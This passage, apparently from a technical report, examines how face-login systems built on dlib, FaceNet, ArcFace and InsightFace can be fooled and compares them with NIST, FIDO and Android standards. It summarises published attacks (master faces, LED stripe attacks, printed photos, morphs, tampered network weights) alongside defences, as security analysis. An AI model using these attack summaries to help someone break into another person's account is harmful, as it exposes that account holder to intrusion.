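Paik and colleagues also made master faces on an ArcFace network of their own and tried them on the other systems. With ElasticFace, thirty of these faces matched 1.18% of the photographs, more than three times as many as ordinary faces did. With five attempts on Amazon's service, they did slightly worse than ordinary faces (0.039% against 0.049%). So master faces sometimes work on a modern network that the attacker hasn't seen, but not reliably.

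The researchers didn't test dlib or FaceNet, and they used only digital images. The closest they came to attacking an open-source library was testing the ArcFace master faces on the network that produced them. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, five attempts matched 0.32% of LFW photographs and thirty matched 2.07%, six to seven times the rate expected from ordinary faces. As a defence, the researchers suggest adding random noise to the scores a commercial service returns, but this wouldn't protect a library that attackers can run on their own computers.

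The master faces for Amazon's service looked like white men, yet they also matched women and people of other ethnicities. Someone reviewing the login photos might therefore notice a mismatch that the software accepted.

### Altering a face to match a chosen person

Altered images work because many tiny changes can add up if they all push in the same direction. Suppose one number in an embedding were a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 1% of the brightness range would typically shift that number by about 0.01. Raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights by the same amount would shift it by 1, a hundred times as much.

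A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it behaves approximately like one when the changes to the image are small. Ordinary differences between photographs are very unlikely to all shift the result in the same direction, so testing on a benchmark such as LFW can fail to reveal the weakness even with thousands of photographs.

In most logins, an attacker can't edit the image after the camera captures it, so researchers have tried changing what the camera sees. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that could help the wearer avoid recognition or pass as another person. They mainly assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the recognition network. That knowledge is hard to get for a secret commercial system, but dlib's trained model is public.

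In a 2020 feasibility study, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues projected patterns of light onto an attacker's face. The attacker needed at least one photograph of the person being impersonated. The researchers tested networks whose internals the attacker knew and networks whose internals were hidden.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, review such methods and their practical drawbacks. People can easily notice strange glasses or stickers, light projection needs special equipment, and the attacker has to compute a new pattern for each face. They list success rates against FaceNet of 100% for stickers and above 85% for projected visible light, but they don't separate avoiding recognition from impersonating someone, and only impersonation gives an attacker access to another person's account.

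Many attacks on a chosen person also need information that a well-designed login wouldn't reveal. Paik and colleagues note that the attacker often has to choose the enrolled photograph or see how similar each attempt is to the enrolled template. Hiding the scores is less effective for an open-source library if the attacker has a photograph of the user, because the attacker can measure distances to that photograph offline. Success then depends on how close the photograph's embedding is to the enrolled template.

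### dlib, FaceNet and ArcFace in ordinary light and under attack

Fang and colleagues tested all three networks on the same people in ordinary light and under an attack that used an LED lamp flickering too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker appears in the photograph as light and dark stripes. An attack succeeded if a network matched two different people who were both photographed under the lamp.

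| | dlib | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on LFW | 99.38% | 99.65% | 99.65% |
| Accuracy on the volunteers in ordinary light | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False matches with narrow stripes | 89% | 100% | 69.3% |
| False matches with wider stripes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False matches with wider stripes, camera farther away | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |

All three networks made no mistakes on the volunteers in normal light, but they couldn't tell any of the volunteers apart when the stripes were wider and the camera was close to the face. The LFW scores didn't predict which network would do best with the stripes. FaceNet and ArcFace had the same score, but with narrow stripes FaceNet accepted every pair of different people and ArcFace accepted about two thirds. dlib had the lowest LFW score, but accepted fewer of these pairs than FaceNet and more than ArcFace.

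These results show that a network can be almost perfect on ordinary photographs and still fail completely under attack. With only three volunteers, they aren't enough to rank the networks or to estimate how often the attack would work on other people. Ten photographs of each person give 300 comparisons between different people, and 69.3% corresponds to 208 of them, but all 300 involve the same three pairs. The paper also doesn't report the thresholds.

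The attacker in this study didn't need a photograph of the user or knowledge of the network's internals, but couldn't choose whom to match and had to see the distances between images to find stripes that worked. The most restrictive condition was that the attacker had to control the lighting at both enrolment and login. The stripes were therefore in both images and may have made their embeddings more similar, much as Parlayıcı and colleagues suggest shared backgrounds do.

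In an ordinary attack on a login, the user would have enrolled in normal light and only the probe image would have stripes. Fang and colleagues didn't test this case, so their false match rates don't apply to it. The results are more relevant to a system in which the same tampered lamp lights every photograph, such as a door terminal that also enrols new employees.

With even wider stripes, dlib's detector missed between 92.8% and 97.7% of faces when the camera was close, and two neural-network detectors missed all of them. These failures would lock out legitimate users but wouldn't let an intruder in.

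The researchers also tried to remove the stripes with an image filter before matching. Against narrow stripes, the filter prevented 33% of the false matches with dlib and about half with FaceNet and ArcFace. Against wider stripes, it prevented 48% with dlib, but only 15% with FaceNet and 13% with ArcFace.

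## Tests of complete face-login systems

An intruder who has a photograph of the user can hold it up to the camera instead of using a master face or an altered image. If the matcher accepts the photograph, it has identified the face correctly, but the login has let in the wrong person.

The false match rate (FMR) doesn't include cases where the system accepts a photograph of the user, and a better matcher doesn't prevent them. If a network has a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 5%, a good photograph of the user should pass about as often as the user does, roughly 95% of the time. At an FNMR of 1%, the photograph would pass about 99% of the time.

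A presentation attack shows the camera a photograph, screen, mask or other artefact in place of the live user. Presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection, is meant to distinguish a live face from an artefact. In a system with PAD, an artefact has to get past both PAD and the matcher. For example, if PAD missed 10% of printed photographs and the matcher accepted 95% of those, one attempt would succeed 9.5% of the time, and ten independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts with the same print would have a lower chance because they aren't independent.

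PAD also rejects some live users. If it rejects 5% of their attempts and the FNMR is also 5%, almost one attempt in ten fails. A developer can make PAD more lenient, but it will then accept more artefacts.

### Signs of a live face

Presentation attack detection (PAD) can use movement as a sign of life. The program may ask the user to nod or turn their head, or look for movements people make without thinking, such as blinking. A still photograph shows neither kind of movement, but a video of the user might, so some systems choose the requested action at random.

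A network trained on live faces and artefacts can also learn to tell them apart by texture, such as the grain of paper, the dots left by a printer or the pixel grid of a screen. This needs only an ordinary camera, but the network may miss an artefact if the material or camera is unlike those in its training data.

Infrared cameras have their own lamp, whose light people can't see. Phone and laptop screens give off hardly any light at the lamp's wavelengths, so a face on a screen normally doesn't appear in the camera's image. Paper reflects the lamp's light, and the faces on some prints still appear.

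Depth sensors measure shape, and a photograph is flat. One way to measure shape is to light the face from the left for one image and from the right for the next. The brightness of a matt surface is roughly ρ cos θ, where ρ is how much light the surface reflects and θ is the angle between the incoming light and the direction the surface faces. Dividing one image by the other removes ρ, and with it whatever is printed on the paper:

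I_left / I_right = cos θ_left / cos θ_right

If the light arrives from 5° to either side, a sheet of paper facing the camera gives a ratio of 1 everywhere. On a real face, a patch on the side of the nose that is turned 40° to the left receives the light at angles of 35° and 45°, so its ratio is about 1.16, while the matching patch on the other side has a ratio of about 0.86. The program has to match each image to the lamp that was on, which is a problem on Linux.

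### Laptop logins in 2008 and 2009

By 2008, Lenovo, Asus and Toshiba were selling laptops with face login that used ordinary webcams. In December of that year Bkis, a Vietnamese security centre, published an advisory about all three companies' systems. Its researchers had tested the latest versions of the software at the highest security setting on laptops with 1.3-megapixel cameras. They logged into Windows Vista accounts "without difficulty" using specially prepared photos or videos of some users.

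eWeek's *Black Hat Shines Light on Security Vulnerabilities for Lenovo, Apple and Others* covers the talk that followed at a security conference on 19 February 2009. In the slides, Nguyen (2009), in *Your face is NOT your password*, rates how often colour images got past each product, with and without "brute force", which presumably means trying many variants of an image.

| Product | Without brute force | With brute force |
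|---|---|---|
| Lenovo Veriface III | high | high |
| Asus SmartLogon | medium | high |
| Toshiba Face Recognition | low | high |

Lenovo's software also accepted grey images at a "high" rate. Judging by the ratings, a limit on failed attempts would probably have protected Toshiba's users much better than Lenovo's.

The slides don't give the numbers of users or attempts behind these words, so "low" could mean one attempt in five or one in fifty. The demonstration shows that these products could fail, but to measure a failure rate, the researchers would have to count all attempts, including unsuccessful ones, on users chosen without regard to whether the attack worked on them.

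Nguyen said the vulnerability could not be fixed and asked the manufacturers to remove the feature. That claim was too broad for face login in general, because later laptops added infrared cameras, but it was a fair warning about products that relied on a webcam. MITRE's *CVE-2009-0655*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes the weakness in Lenovo's product as allowing someone at the computer to log in with a "plain image" of the authorised user.

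### Nine tests of InsightFace

*Vulnerability of Open-source Face Recognition Systems to Blackbox Attacks*, a 2023 case study by Sadman, Hasan and colleagues from Queen's University in Canada, tested whether InsightFace would accept manipulated pictures. The researchers used InsightFace's web demonstration with a model trained on more than 2 million images of over 50,000 people. They kept the default setting, which declares a match when two images have a similarity score above 0.2.

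The researchers collected 15 pictures of well-known people and ran three test cases for each of three attacks. In the face-swap test, an online tool put one person's face into another person's picture. In the morphing test, software blended two people's faces into one. For the "presentation" test, the researchers wrote a program that changed a picture's colours, sharpness and contrast to imitate a print, instead of showing a printed photograph to a camera.

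| Test case | Face swap | Morph | Simulated print |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.305, match | 0.642, match | 0.340, match |
| B | 0.327, match | 0.652, match | 0.305, match |
| C | 0.306, match | 0.454, match | 0.072, no match |

InsightFace accepted eight of the nine pictures: all three face swaps, all three morphs and two of the three simulated prints. Three successes in three tests show with 95% confidence only that the true acceptance rate is above 37%, and two successes in three tests show only that it is above about 14%. Even these limits assume a random sample of test cases, but the researchers chose the pictures themselves.

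Sadman and colleagues count every match as an error, which is questionable. A simulated print shows the same person as the original, so a matcher that recognises that person is working correctly. The one result they count as correct, the print that scored 0.072, looks like an ordinary false non-match, and nothing in the system had detected the manipulation. Similarly, the face-swapped picture in the attack they describe contains the victim's face, so one would expect an accurate network to match it with the victim.

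The morphs are more concerning because a blend of two people might match both. If a morph were enrolled as a template, both people could use the same account. But the researchers compared each morph with only one of its two sources, so the scores don't show whether the morphs would match both people.

They also compared each manipulated picture with its original. In a real login, the enrolled template would normally come from another photograph, with different lighting and a different expression, so the scores would probably be lower.

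The study does confirm that this demonstration has no check for manipulated images. The researchers point out that InsightFace never claimed that it did, and they recommend adding such checks, which is sensible advice for anyone building a login. The eight matches are not an estimate of how often an intruder would get in.

### When the image doesn't come from the camera

The face swaps and morphs exist only as digital images. Sadman and colleagues note that to use one, an attacker would have to replace the video before it reaches the software or log in from their own device. PAD that looks for paper or screens in front of the lens may not detect this. PAD results from the attacker's own phone are worthless, because the attacker can change the program. In *The Living Dead*, a conference talk on face recognition in mobile apps, Wang (2023) says more generally that no operation on such a device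 can be trusted.

Uploaded files can cause false matches even when the matcher correctly compares the faces it is given. SecuRing's *Before you implement Face Recognition to your app* reports such matches from the commercial services Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition and Face++. The security company's tester made files that displayed one face on screen while the service compared another. The tester recommends converting every upload to a single plain format before comparing or storing it, and making sure that it contains only one visible face. An application built on dlib or InsightFace needs the same precautions if it accepts uploads.

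### Howdy, a Linux login built on dlib

Howdy lets Linux users log in, unlock the screen or approve administrator commands by looking at the camera. Its developer is Lem Severein, according to Linux Magazine's *Facial authentication with Howdy*, and LinuxReviews' *Howdy* dates the first release to February 2018. openSUSE's *Windows Hello™ style authentication for Linux* lists the files in a user's package of version 2.6.1, which include dlib's face-recognition network and its five-point landmark model. Howdy therefore uses the same 2017 network as face_recognition.

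Howdy is designed for laptops with an infrared camera and lamp. The project's introductory page says that this makes it harder to fool than normal face recognition, but warns that a similar-looking person or a well-printed photo could still fool it. The page describes Howdy as "in no way as secure as a password" and tells users in capital letters not to make it their only authentication method.

The benchmark accuracy of dlib's matcher may not hold for infrared images, because its training photographs, like those in LFW, were presumably almost all taken in visible light. A contributor to the Fedora mailing list (2020) wished that Howdy had been through tests as strict as NIST's. No published FMR or FNMR for Howdy with an infrared camera has been found.

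#### Infrared without depth

Howdy imitates Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login, but uses ordinary 2D recognition and doesn't measure depth. When Tshimbalanga (2018) proposed including Howdy in the Fedora distribution, the developer Benjamin Berg replied that Windows Hello, as he understood it, builds a 3D model of the face from two separate flashes. He called Howdy's approach much less secure and thought that integrating it would give users "a false sense of security". Tshimbalanga, who had packaged Howdy himself, agreed.

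In LorenDB's June 2025 Hacker News thread *Howdy*, the program's main developer explained why it can't reliably use brightness to distinguish a face from a sheet of paper. Linux treats the infrared camera as an ordinary USB camera and loses its synchronisation with the lamps. Howdy then can't reliably identify which image was lit from the left and which from the right, so it can't calculate the brightness ratio needed for the check.

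Version 3.0 of Howdy, still a beta, lets users require an action, such as a nod, before the login goes through. The developer says this makes Howdy harder to fool, but repeats that it will never be completely secure. Installations that don't require an action rely only on the infrared image and the matcher.

#### A password as an alternative

Many users will take the advice not to rely on Howdy alone as a reason to keep their password, but how much this helps depends on the configuration. ArchWiki's *Howdy*, a guide for Arch Linux users, sets the program as "sufficient", which means that an accepted face completes the login without a password.

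Suppose a thief has a 0.1% chance of guessing the password and a 10% chance of passing the face check. The thief's chance of getting in is 10.1% if either is enough and 0.01% if the login requires both. A password that serves only as a fallback keeps the owner from being locked out but doesn't make the computer harder to break into.

Another concern is that a user may approve one program's request while believing it is another's. A 2024 vulnerability report described this risk in fprintd, the Linux fingerprint login. In *Security vulnerability in fprintd*, Shahrabani relays a developer's reply that this can happen with any external login method apart from a password. The supplier disputes that fprintd is at fault, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-37408* (2024) lists the distribution as not affected, describing the problem as a limitation of how command-line programs request authentication.

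Face login seems more exposed to this than fingerprint login, because people have to touch a fingerprint reader but look at their screen all day. A program that requests administrator rights could get them from a user who is present, alive and correctly recognised but never meant to approve anything. Howdy's nod check would help as well.

#### Stored snapshots

Some versions of Howdy save a picture each time someone tries to log in. ArchWiki says this "can be considered a security hole", because anyone who gains access to the snapshot folder can find an image from a successful login and use it to impersonate that user. It says other photographs of the user might work too, but that Howdy makes the attack too easy. A picture from a successful login has an advantage over one from the web, because it comes from the same camera Howdy uses and the matcher has already accepted it. ArchWiki advises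 users to turn off snapshots of both failed and successful logins.

A commenter in LorenDB's thread also complained that the program stores the user's facial data unencrypted. Another replied that encrypting the whole disk solves this, and that a thief with an unencrypted disk could simply browse the owner's photo albums.

#### Howdy's status in 2026

Howdy's latest stable version is still 2.6.1, from September 2020. In July 2026, UbuntuHandbook (*Biopass*, 2026) wrote that Howdy had not been updated for more than a year. New users can still find it easily. NixOS, another Linux distribution, lists Howdy among the new modules in its 26.05 release, and a code change by K900 lets administrators turn it on with a setting.

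Fedora, by contrast, did not integrate Howdy into its desktop edition, though not because of a security review. The request, which ngompa had opened about four years earlier in *Howdy integration*, was closed as "Won't fix" because nobody was working on it. A participant in that discussion quoted a developer called Benjamin, who had looked at the program and considered it "a horribly unsafe mess". The quotation gives no details, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

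No formal security review of Howdy by a distribution has been found, nor any published vulnerability entry. This is weak evidence that the program is safe, because researchers have little reason to report a weakness that the developer has already disclosed, and Howdy's developer states in the documentation that a photograph may work. Lenovo's product did receive an entry for accepting a photograph, but Lenovo had advertised it as a security feature.

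### Liveness checks in newer Linux tools

Two newer Linux tools include PAD, which Howdy lacks. One is Biopass, which supports faces and fingerprints and recognises people with a network called EdgeFace. UbuntuHandbook reports that another model checks whether the face in front of the camera is real or a photo, video replay or mask, and that the program can also use an infrared camera for this.

In *Introducing Biopass*, Nguyễn (2026) describes Biopass's anti-spoofing check as basic protection against photographs that doesn't need an expensive infrared camera. But he lists better anti-spoofing as future work in the same post and writes, "Current model is quite inaccurate." Biopass then used a network called MobileNetV3. By July, UbuntuHandbook listed a different model, minifas, as the default, so the remark may no longer apply. Neither page gives an error rate for either model.

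Gundu Labs' *Gaze* combines ArcFace with a liveness network called MiniFASNet-V2. The liveness check runs after the match and is enabled in the sample configuration, with a threshold of 0.8. The introductory page doesn't report how many photographs or live users score above or below 0.8. Without those figures, the threshold is as hard to interpret as dlib's distance of 0.6 would be without a test on pairs of faces. Gundu Labs recommends keeping the standard login as a fallback in high-security environments, but this has the weakness described above if a face alone is still enough to log in.

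Both tools have other settings that reduce the risk, even if the liveness network performs poorly. Biopass can require another method, such as a password, instead of the camera for administrator commands. It also lets users limit the number of attempts and set a delay between them. Gaze's sample configuration cancels face login if the laptop lid is closed or someone is connecting remotely.

A developer could test a PAD model with modest effort. If the model stops all 300 of a set of different printed photographs of enrolled users, the rule of three gives a miss rate below 1% for prints of that kind, with 95% confidence. This result wouldn't apply to screens or masks, which need their own tests. The developer would also need to test the model on several hundred live users in ordinary rooms to measure how many of them it rejects.

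### Phones and laptops with dedicated sensors

People have also fooled systems with dedicated sensors, which should make photographs much easier to reject. *Windows 10 Facial Recognition*, a notice from Bangladesh's government computer-security team (BGD e-GOV CIRT), reports that a printed photograph got past Windows Hello, which uses an infrared sensor. Microsoft released updates to fix the flaw.

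Windows Hello and Howdy may both have accepted printed photographs, or could accept them, but that doesn't make them equally secure. Windows Hello has access to depth information that Howdy can't reliably obtain, so it probably rejects more photographs. Measuring the difference would require presenting the same set of artefacts to both systems and counting how many each one accepts.

A sensor is also useful only if the software uses its measurements. A developer working with a depth camera reported on the Intel Community forum that the face tracker detected faces in photographs, even in its depth and infrared modes. The tracker apparently didn't use the depth data to reject flat faces. The developer also considered facial movement an unreliable liveness check, and found that checking for a pulse required the user to stay in front of the camera for too long.

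Commenters in LorenDB's thread describe Apple's Face ID as essentially a 3D camera, while one believes that Google's Pixel phones unlock with ordinary 2D images. If the Pixel claim is right, Google considers an ordinary camera good enough for unlocking a phone. That wouldn't make dlib with a webcam good enough, because Google can design its own PAD and test it on the exact camera in each model, while Howdy and its successors have to work with whatever camera the user's laptop contains.

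Depth is least useful against masks, because they are shaped like faces. Sadman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which masks fooled both 2D and 3D face recognition, and surface texture was more useful than shape for detecting them. They also mention an experiment with a camera that records seven spectral bands, in which printed faces still posed a threat and were hard to detect. A system that has to withstand both prints and masks will probably need to combine several of these signals.

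## What authentication standards require and what a library leaves out

US government agencies may not accept a face as the only proof of who is logging in to an online service. The current NIST rules, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), allow a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a security key. The service must also offer an alternative that doesn't use biometrics. The reasons given in the guidelines include that the false match rate (FMR) doesn't account for active impersonation, and that a face isn't a secret, since anyone can photograph it.

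These rules cover logins over a network, not doors, and private developers don't have to follow them. They are still useful for judging dlib and FaceNet, as are the FIDO Alliance's certification scheme and Google's requirements for Android devices, because all three limit both false matches and the acceptance of artefacts such as printed photographs.

### The current limits

NIST requires a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 or better for unaltered faces, in every demographic group and at one fixed threshold. It recommends a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 5%. Face recognition must include presentation attack detection (PAD), and NIST recommends an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7% in tests. IAPAR measures how often the complete system accepts attempts made with one kind of artefact.

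The rules used to be more lenient. NIST previously allowed an FMR of up to 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. In a comment to NIST, Meier of the face-verification company FaceTec quotes a draft that only recommended PAD and set the IAPAR limit at 15%. FaceTec wanted a limit of zero, which no test could confirm.

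The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) describe how this industry group certifies the biometric part of a login device. An accredited laboratory tests everything from the camera to the final decision, so a library can be certified only as part of a product. Of the four certification levels, BioLevels 1 and 2 require 25 test subjects, and BioLevels 1+ and 2+ require 245.

The rule of three explains these numbers. 25 people form 300 pairs, and if none of them match, the FMR is below 1 in 100. 245 people form 29,890 pairs, which support a limit of about 1 in 10,000. The main table in the requirements sets the first limit for BioLevel 2 and the second for BioLevel 2+, but a later paragraph applies the stricter limit to both. That looks like a mistake, because 25 people are too few to demonstrate a rate that low.

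The laboratory also tries 14 kinds of artefact. At BioLevels 2 and 2+, no kind may succeed in more than 7% of attempts.

Google's compatibility rules for Android divide biometric sensors into three classes, all of which need a false acceptance rate below 1 in 50,000. Class 3, the strongest, may accept up to 7% of artefacts, Class 2 up to 20% and Class 1 up to 30%. According to Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, these are overall limits, and a single kind of artefact may succeed up to 40% of the time. If one kind succeeded in 40% of attempts and nine others in 3% each, the average would be 6.7%, low enough for Class 3, but an attacker who knew this would use the kind that succeeds most often. Critics cited in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* also consider 7% too lenient and prefer a limit closer to 1%.

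NIST and the FIDO Alliance take their test methods from two international standards, ISO/IEC 19795-1 for measuring biometric error rates and ISO/IEC 30107-3 for testing PAD. The Biometrics Security iTC (2023), an expert group, told NIST that the group's own guidance doesn't require full compliance with ISO/IEC 19795-1, to keep testing affordable.

The table compares the strictest FIDO and Android levels with what is known about dlib and FaceNet. "Not measured" means there is no known published figure.

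| | NIST | FIDO BioLevel 2+ | Android Class 3 | dlib | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches, unaltered faces | 1 in 10,000 or better, in every demographic group | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 50,000 | not measured at a strict threshold; about 1 in 160 estimated from LFW | 1 in 1,000 in Google's own test |
| Genuine users rejected | below 5% (recommended) | below 5% | below 10% (recommended) | not measured at a strict threshold | 10.6% in the same test |
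| Artefacts accepted | below 7% (recommended) | at most 7% of each kind | at most 7% overall | not measured | not measured |
| PAD | required | part of the test | recommended | none | none |
| Failed attempts allowed before a delay or lockout | 5, or 10 with PAD | covered by separate FIDO rules | at most 20 | no limit | no limit |
| Protection of the camera's images | sensor check recommended | not part of this test | required | none | none |
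| Face sufficient on its own | no | not part of this test | yes, with a PIN, pattern or password at least every 72 hours | developer decides | developer decides |
| Test method | ISO/IEC 19795-1 and 30107-3 | ISO/IEC 19795-1 and 30107-3 | Google's own protocol | LFW | LFW and Google's photographs |

dlib's estimated FMR is about 60 times NIST's limit. FaceNet's result is ten times the limit, and at that setting Google's network already rejected twice as many genuine pairs as NIST recommends. A stricter threshold would reject even more. Both comparisons are rough, because the photographs didn't come from a login camera, and the FaceNet figures don't apply to the versions that developers can download.

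The FIDO and Android limits also apply to a slightly different measure from the FMR. The FIDO Alliance measures false acceptances per transaction, which may include several attempts. A program that compares ten video frames and accepts the user if any one of them matches can have a false acceptance rate up to ten times its FMR.

### Attacks outside the tests

The organisations that set these limits don't treat a low false match rate as proof of security. The FIDO Alliance notes that the rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. Google made the same point in the Android Developers Blog (2018) when it introduced a separate measure for spoofing.

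The spoofing tests have gaps too. Android's face test covers printed photographs, pictures and videos on screens, and 3D-printed masks. Testers cut out a printed face, bend it at the cheeks and make holes for their own eyes, which can fool a system that looks for blinking. But the test mainly concerns copies of the user's face and, according to Google's documentation, doesn't address attacks with LEDs or with patterns that work like master prints. Nobody had shown that such attacks work against depth-based systems, but Google considered it plausible that someone would.

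Under the same protocol, an artefact counts only if the system would accept it as the user with PAD switched off. This rule makes sense for testing PAD, but it excludes most pictures of walls, coats and other non-face images. A phone could therefore pass without anyone having measured how often it matches such images to the user.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO/IEC, 2023) likewise covers only attacks at the capture device and excludes overall system security. It does not cover an attacker who replaces the camera's video with a prepared file.

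### What a project would have to add

A developer building a login on dlib or FaceNet first needs a threshold based on the system's own impostor data. The developer would use the system's camera to photograph people similar to the expected users, then choose the threshold on one group and measure the FMR on another. A company with 50 employees has only 1,225 pairs of different people, enough to support an FMR of about 1 in 400, so it would need outside volunteers. Testing each demographic group to NIST's standard would take about 245 people per group.

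A measured threshold reduces accidental matches between strangers, and a stricter one also makes look-alikes and master faces less likely to match. The test by Rathgeb and colleagues showed that it helps less against look-alikes. No usable threshold stops a good photograph of the user. dlib may also reject too many genuine users at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, in which case the project needs a different network.

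To keep out non-face images, the program should leave face detection on and stop if it finds no face. A recognisability filter can reject badly blurred or dark faces and is most useful at enrolment. A master face would pass both checks because it is a clear portrait.

PAD addresses the attack that needs the least skill, holding up a photograph of the user. It may also stop a master face, because an attacker at the camera has to display it on paper or a screen. It doesn't stop look-alikes, who present their own live faces, and it may not detect a flickering lamp that puts stripes on a live face. The developer has to test each kind of artefact separately. If one of 14 kinds succeeds half the time and the others always fail, the average success rate over equal numbers of attempts is only 3.6%.

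#### A trusted camera and a protected decision

PAD is of little use if an attacker can feed a video straight into the software. For Classes 2 and 3, Android devices must compare faces in an environment isolated from the main operating system, and an attacker who controls that system must not be able to insert images that pass as the user's. A Python library can't provide this protection because it runs as an ordinary program and processes whatever images it receives.

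A trusted camera path would address the injected face swaps and morphs that Sadman and colleagues describe. It wouldn't help against a photograph held in front of the lens, because the image would still come from the trusted camera.

Experts disagree about where faces should be compared. Fox-IT's *Matty McMattface*, a 2017 white paper from the security company NCC Group, recommends comparing them on a server for sensitive applications, because an attacker could tamper with the comparison on a phone. Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparing them on the user's device, because a central system is open to attacks on a larger scale.

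A cryptographic key can reduce the first risk. The device keeps the key in protected hardware and uses it to answer a challenge from the server only after the face matches. An attacker who only changes the app's result from "no match" to "match" still can't produce the right response. This works only if the comparison result can't be forged before it reaches the protected hardware, and a dlib program running on the main operating system can't guarantee that.

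#### Attempts, templates and a fallback

NIST's rules allow a system up to five consecutive failed attempts, or ten if it has adequate presentation attack detection (PAD). After that, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each attempt. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with PAD, it must disable biometric authentication.

The effect of these limits depends heavily on the FMR. The table gives the chance that at least one of several strangers would match, if each tried once and the comparisons were independent.

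| FMR | 5 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (NIST's limit) | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 160 (estimate for dlib) | 3% | 27% |

Limits on attempts also make it harder to try out master faces or improve an altered image step by step, especially if the login doesn't reveal the distance. They can't stop an image that works the first time, and an attacker with many accounts to target can stay below the limit on each. Five attempts on each of 1,000 accounts make 5,000 comparisons, which would produce about 31 false matches at dlib's estimated rate and an average of 0.5 at the maximum rate NIST allows.

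The same limits on attempts protect less well against artefacts. If a system accepts 7% of printed photographs and allows ten attempts, an attacker has about a 52% chance of getting in, assuming the attempts are independent. This is a good reason to require a physical authenticator as well.

Stored templates need protection from both reading and writing. With a stolen template and a public network such as dlib's, an attacker can search offline for an image that matches, without using up any login attempts. An attacker who can change the template file can enrol their own face. Ordinary password hashing doesn't work for templates because it requires exactly the same input each time, and no two photographs give exactly the same embedding. Encryption helps if the key is kept somewhere the attacker can't reach. Temoshok and colleagues mention protection schemes that would let a user revoke a stolen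 template, but note that few are available.

Android devices must also ask for the PIN, pattern or password before adding a new face. NIST requires systems to erase the images from a login immediately after any permitted use, such as updating the template. Some versions of Howdy keep login snapshots, which this rule would forbid. None of these measures affects photographs of the user already on the web.

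Finally, users need another way to log in. A fallback helps people whom the network often rejects, and anyone locked out by bad lighting or by an intruder's failed attempts. It doesn't stop false matches, and an intruder can use it instead if it is easier to defeat than the face check.

Requiring an explicit action, such as pressing a button, would prevent some accidental approvals. Both NIST and Google call for this because a camera may recognise someone who just happens to be looking at it. The action confirms that the user meant to approve something, but not that they knew which program made the request.

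### Altered weights

All these additions rely on the recognition network being the one its developers released. A developer who downloads the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes embeddings, usually can't tell by looking at them whether someone has changed them.

In *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), Zehavi and Shamir showed that an attacker can alter a face-recognition network so that it matches two chosen people to each other, or fails to recognise one chosen person, while still working almost normally for everyone else.

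A little geometry shows why this is possible. Let a and b be the average embeddings of two people, and let u be the vector of length 1 that points from b towards a. The attacker replaces every embedding f with

f′ = f − (f · u)u

This removes the only direction in which the two averages differ. For example, if a is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and b is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), they are 0.8 apart and don't match at a threshold of 0.6. Setting the first number to zero makes both (0, 0.2, 0.1), so the distance between them is zero. Individual photographs vary around these averages, so some pairs may still fail to match. Other people's vectors lose only one direction out of 128, so the distances between them usually change little.

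If the network's last layer computes weighted sums, the attacker can build this change into that layer's weights. The altered file has the same size and format as the original, and the program that uses it needs no changes.

A test on LFW would probably miss the attack, because the dataset is unlikely to contain both people, let alone a comparison between them. Comparing all enrolled users with each other would reveal a change that merges two of them, but not one that merges a user with an outsider.

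A cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file, offers better protection because any change to the weights would almost certainly change the hash. The developer compares the hash of the downloaded file with the one the original publisher provides. It is best to get the publisher's hash through a separate channel, since someone who can replace the weights on a website may also be able to replace the hash posted there. The program should repeat the check when it loads the file, in case someone has altered it since the download. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, so it does not protect against a dishonest publisher.

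### A face as one of several factors

Defenders of these libraries can reply that a face check doesn't have to be secure on its own. NIST accepts biometrics as part of multi-factor authentication. If a service already requires a security key and a password, adding a face check that every user must also pass can't admit anyone the other two would have stopped. Even if a thief who had both the key and the password could pass the face check 30% of the time, it would still stop 70% of those attempts.

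This argument is sound if the face check is required in addition to the password, but it fails if a matching face lets users skip the password, as with Howdy's "sufficient" setting.

The benefit also depends on who the attacker is. A colleague who takes someone's security key probably knows what the owner looks like and can find a photograph, so a face check without PAD does little to stop them. A stranger who finds the key on a train may not know whose face to show. Even as a second factor, a face check has to meet NIST's limits for false matches and include PAD, so dlib or FaceNet alone would not comply.

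### Convenience where little is at stake

A weak face check is better than nothing for someone who might otherwise leave a computer unlocked to avoid typing a password. Google accepts a similar argument, since it lets Class 1 sensors on Android devices unlock the screen even if they accept up to 30% of artefacts. According to Fox-IT's white paper, the risk is lower because an attacker usually needs physical access to the device as well as good pictures of its owner.

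This is a good defence of using dlib to personalise a greeting or choose a user's profile on a shared screen at home. It can also justify using dlib to unlock a hobbyist's laptop if the owner understands the risk and would otherwise have no lock.

Google's policy for Class 1 sensors doesn't justify copying only its lenient part, because the policy also restricts how these sensors are used. They must have a false acceptance rate below 1 in 50,000. The device must require the PIN, pattern or password at least every 24 hours, and also after four idle hours or three failed attempts. Other apps can't use these sensors for authentication, so a match doesn't open a banking app. If a sensor accepts more than 7% of artefacts, the device must warn the user that it may be less secure than a strong PIN or password.

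A face match that unlocks a desktop may also give access to saved passwords, email and administrator commands, and email can be used to reset the passwords of other accounts. A developer who considers the risk low should check what someone could do in the first few minutes after a false match.

### Newer open models

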